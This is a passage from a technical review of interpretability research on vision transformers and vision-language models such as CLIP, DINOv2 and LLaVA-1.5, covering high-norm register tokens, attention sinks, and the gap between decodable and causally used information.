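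CLIP never makes this comparison itself, so the result does not necessarily mean that the background contains most of the information about the object. The last attention step transforms each patch's vector before the patch affects the class token. Suppose object patches have a value of −1 along the direction for "mug" and background patches have +1. If the attention step reverses the sign, the object patches raise the score for "mug" and the background patches lower it. In *TraceCLIP*, the patches' contributions to the class token matched object locations much better than the patch tokens themselves did, which is consistent with this possibility.

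Schaffer and colleagues prove that a toy one-layer transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule in infinitely many ways. In some of them the object's patches match its name, while in others the background patches do. In most of the real classifiers they tested, the object's patches scored higher than the background in over 90% of images, but in the small version of DeiT this happened in only 1.4%, although that model classified images accurately.

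*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* interprets high background scores as a sign that information about the object has spread to the background. Part of its evidence is that a classifier was no less accurate when up to 70% of the patches were masked, starting with the highest-scoring ones. But the masking covered pixels in the input image, so the tokens at those positions could still collect information about the object from other patches. The model may therefore have needed the background's tokens even though it didn't need the background's pixels.

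### Register-like tokens

A few tokens in large Vision Transformers have much larger norms than the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), mainly using DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text or labels. In its largest version, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background areas.

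Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one token at a time. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

The high-norm tokens contained less information about their own location and more about the whole image than other patch tokens did, although their advantage on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model discards the contents of uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store and process global information. They then trained models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, apparently because the registers served the same purpose, and accuracy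 on most tasks stayed about the same or rose slightly.

High-norm tokens don't occur in every model. Darcet and colleagues found them in only the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but they also found them in a mid-sized version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in that version of OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could make the tokens appear at any position in the image. They could also move the high norms into an extra token outside the image, which left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off everywhere reduced accuracy by about 20%.

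OpenCLIP therefore needs its high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be in any particular position. Jiang and colleagues say that a bias term in the attention step could also replace them, which suggests that they serve partly to absorb attention, a function that wouldn't require any information about the image. CLIP may also need them for only part of the computation, because *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* improved image-text retrieval by up to 2.3 percentage points by replacing such tokens with ordinary neighbouring tokens in the final layers.

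The positions of these tokens are also unstable. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch both horizontally and vertically. In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, 529 of the 576 patches have identical pixels in both crops. They calculated how far the class token's attention would have to move to turn one crop's attention map into the other's. The average was 5.2 patches for high-norm tokens and 1.5 for the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since attention to a handful of tokens changes more abruptly than attention spread over hundreds. Even so, a small change in the surroundings often moved the high-norm tokens elsewhere.

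This matters for causal tracing because noise or blur could also move the high-norm tokens. If a piece of wall has a high-norm token in the clean run but an ordinary one in the corrupted run, restoring the clean token adds a high-norm token at that position. This could change the score even if the token contains nothing about the picture. Researchers could check this by inserting a high-norm token from an unrelated photograph instead. If the score rose by the same amount, Γ would reflect the token's general role rather than its contents.

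### Local and global features

Ro and colleagues also separated local from global information in CLIP's tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each token down into features, then shifted the crop. They classed features that stayed on the same part of the picture as local and those that moved as global. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, global features were about 19 times as active in high-norm tokens as in ordinary ones. Local features were about 1.8 times as active in high-norm tokens, but in two other versions of CLIP they were less active in those tokens. Ro and colleagues think these local features may describe the background.

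They removed each group of features in turn and trained new classifiers on what remained. The table gives the results for the same encoder. The segmentation score is the average IoU between predicted and correct regions. For depth error, lower is better.

| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| Global | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
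| Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Without the local features, the classifiers could still identify the main object but were much worse at outlining regions. Either group was enough to identify the object, which is further evidence of redundancy. However, the experiment doesn't show which features CLIP uses for its own score or LLaVA-1.5 uses for its answers.

### Are register-like tokens the same in every image?

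Two studies of LLaVA-1.5 7B disagree about what the high-norm tokens from its encoder contain. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) typically found three to five of these tokens per image. Each received an average of 1.13% of the answer tokens' attention, about seven times as much as an ordinary visual token. To find out what the tokens contained, they passed visual tokens through the language model with attention between them blocked, and recorded which words the model predicted. For 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm tokens were strongly associated with the main object, and the other tokens much less so.

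They also tested the model on 600 questions to see how it used these tokens. When it received only the high-norm tokens, it did well on questions about the general content of simple pictures. On detailed questions about complex pictures, it did better without those tokens. A run with no visual tokens would help interpret the first result, because the model may be able to answer some questions from their wording alone.

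By contrast, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, describe the high-norm tokens as placeholders that hardly depend on the image. When they averaged the high-norm tokens within each of 1,000 images, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The closest entry in the language model's vocabulary was the meaningless fragment "igh". Removing the tokens changed the average score over several benchmarks only from 52.7 to 52.8.

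A cosine similarity that high still leaves room for information about the image, as Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explain. Suppose two vectors share a component of length c, and each also has an image-specific component of length s, at right angles to everything else. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2}.$$

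If c is 100 and s is 10, the similarity is 0.99, even though the image-specific components are orthogonal. Lappe and Giese found that trained registers in DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.9989 between images. Most of the vector's length came from a few very large values. The network scales these down before attention, which can then use the smaller values that vary with the image.

They also tested whether DINOv2 uses this information by letting the class token in the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did. This is good evidence that registers can contain useful information about the image. However, these registers were purpose-built tokens in an encoder trained without text, so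 this finding may not apply to high-norm patches in LLaVA-1.5.

The high-norm tokens may be enough to answer a question about the general content of a picture, yet removing them may have no effect because other tokens contain the same information. This would help reconcile the results of Luo and colleagues with those of Fan and colleagues. The studies still conflict on attention. Fan and colleagues say that the language model largely ignores these tokens, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it gives them a lot of attention. The groups used different norm thresholds, 75 and 100, so they may not have measured exactly the same tokens.

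Tracing could help settle whether these tokens contain anything specific to the image. A token that is the same in every image and stays in place under corruption would have a Γ of 0. A high Γ would therefore mean that the token contains information about the image or that the corruption moved it.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, offer a third account, in which high-norm tokens store background texture. They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2-small and asked another model, Gemma 3, to describe the patches on which each feature was most active. For high-norm tokens, the descriptions mainly mentioned background and texture. But Gemma 3 described the patches' pixels, not the tokens' contents, so we'd expect the same descriptions for any token on plain background, even one that contained a summary of the whole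 picture. Varma and colleagues got similar results when they compared the features with text in CLIP, which is somewhat better evidence.

They also removed the five most active features from each type of token and measured how much the model's representation of the image changed. Its similarity to the original fell by 0.31% for high-norm tokens and by 48.17% for the trained registers in another version of the model. However, removing the five least active features from the registers lowered the similarity by 47.05%, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what the features mean.

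The choice of model is a bigger problem. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm outliers in DINOv2-small, so the tokens Varma and colleagues selected, the 2.37% with the largest norms, may have been ordinary patches. If so, the study isn't evidence of what register-like tokens contain.

### Attention sinks in the language model

Visual tokens can also attract attention for reasons that arise in the language model. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5 7B attends heavily to certain visual tokens unrelated to the current word. The same tokens stand out whether the word is "knife" or "cup". They have extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as does the beginning-of-text marker, a well-known attention sink in language models.

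Kang and colleagues then tested whether the attention reflected real influence by removing these tokens and, for comparison, the same number of random visual tokens. Removing the sinks had no significant effect on performance. Fan and colleagues also removed visual sinks that form in the language model, and the average benchmark score stayed at 52.7. Attention moved from the visual sinks to similar sinks in the text, which may explain why the score did not fall.

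Kang and colleagues improved the model's performance on several kinds of task by moving attention from the sinks to other visual tokens in the attention heads that focus most on the image.

These results may not apply to the high-norm tokens from the encoder. Luo and colleagues found that these tokens have extreme values in other dimensions (982, 2494 and 3263) and warned that earlier work may have confused the two kinds of sink.

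### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A classifier can predict an object's name from a vector in many ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the classifier's success doesn't show which of these ways, if any, the model uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer Vision Transformer to count black shapes. They found that some information in the model was readable but unused, and some was used but hardly readable. In one experiment, they ran the model on an image with a square and a rectangle, and on a second image with only the square. They copied the square's token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Copying the token in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1.

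The square's pixels were identical in both images, so its token could differ only because attention had brought in information about the rectangle. The experiment shows that a token can affect an answer through information from elsewhere in the image.

Classifier accuracy was a poor guide to which tokens affected the answer. In the middle layers, copying the square's token changed the answer, but classifiers couldn't reliably read the count from it. In the final layers, they read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect. They also read it from the class token with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers onwards, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

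The tokens in the middle layers probably contained only a rough count. In an image with three shapes, restoring the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The classifiers may also have had too little training data, since Huang and Chang trained them on about 750 images to read vectors of 768 numbers. Part of the mismatch in the final layers comes from the architecture, because patch tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention step. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they didn't test whether copying background tokens could change the count.

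A similar mismatch occurs in Qwen3-VL-8B, a much larger model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined the last token of the prompt and found that the direction with the strongest effect on the model was only 54% accurate at predicting which of two tasks the model was doing, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

In other cases, models do use what classifiers can read. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trained classifiers to read the properties of diagrams from the vectors of four vision-language models. It then substituted an average vector for the vectors that the classifiers read best. All four models became worse at answering questions about the colour and shape of the diagram's nodes and the colour of its lines.

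### Which explanations do interventions support?

The best evidence for the idea that attention copies information about an object into tokens elsewhere comes from interventions. One is the counting experiment. Another is the background swaps by Cui and colleagues, which still changed answers about left and right as late as layer 24 of the language model. The removal studies also found useful information in the tokens around an object, although some of it may come from what those patches show.

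This copying matters more for some questions than for others. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model counted black stones. When the experimenters replaced the encoder's tokens for one to four stones with background noise, the count almost always fell by exactly the number of stones replaced, so any copies elsewhere had no visible effect on the answer. The location of an object's tokens may therefore predict those tokens' influence well when the model counts separate objects, but poorly when it answers questions about the objects' order.

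The evidence on register-like tokens is more mixed. Jiang and colleagues showed by intervention that OpenCLIP needs them somewhere, and Luo and colleagues showed that LLaVA-1.5 can answer some general questions from them alone. But LLaVA-1.5 can usually recognise objects in everyday photographs without them. The evidence on whether they mainly contain a summary of the image, a nearly constant signal or background texture is still largely descriptive. In language models, by contrast, the removal tests give good reason to doubt that attention sinks explain the influence of tokens outside the target.

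The evidence that background patches closely match an object's name is only descriptive. To test whether this match affects the model's answer, researchers could remove only the component of the background tokens that matches the name, then compare the effect with that of removing an equally large component in a random direction.
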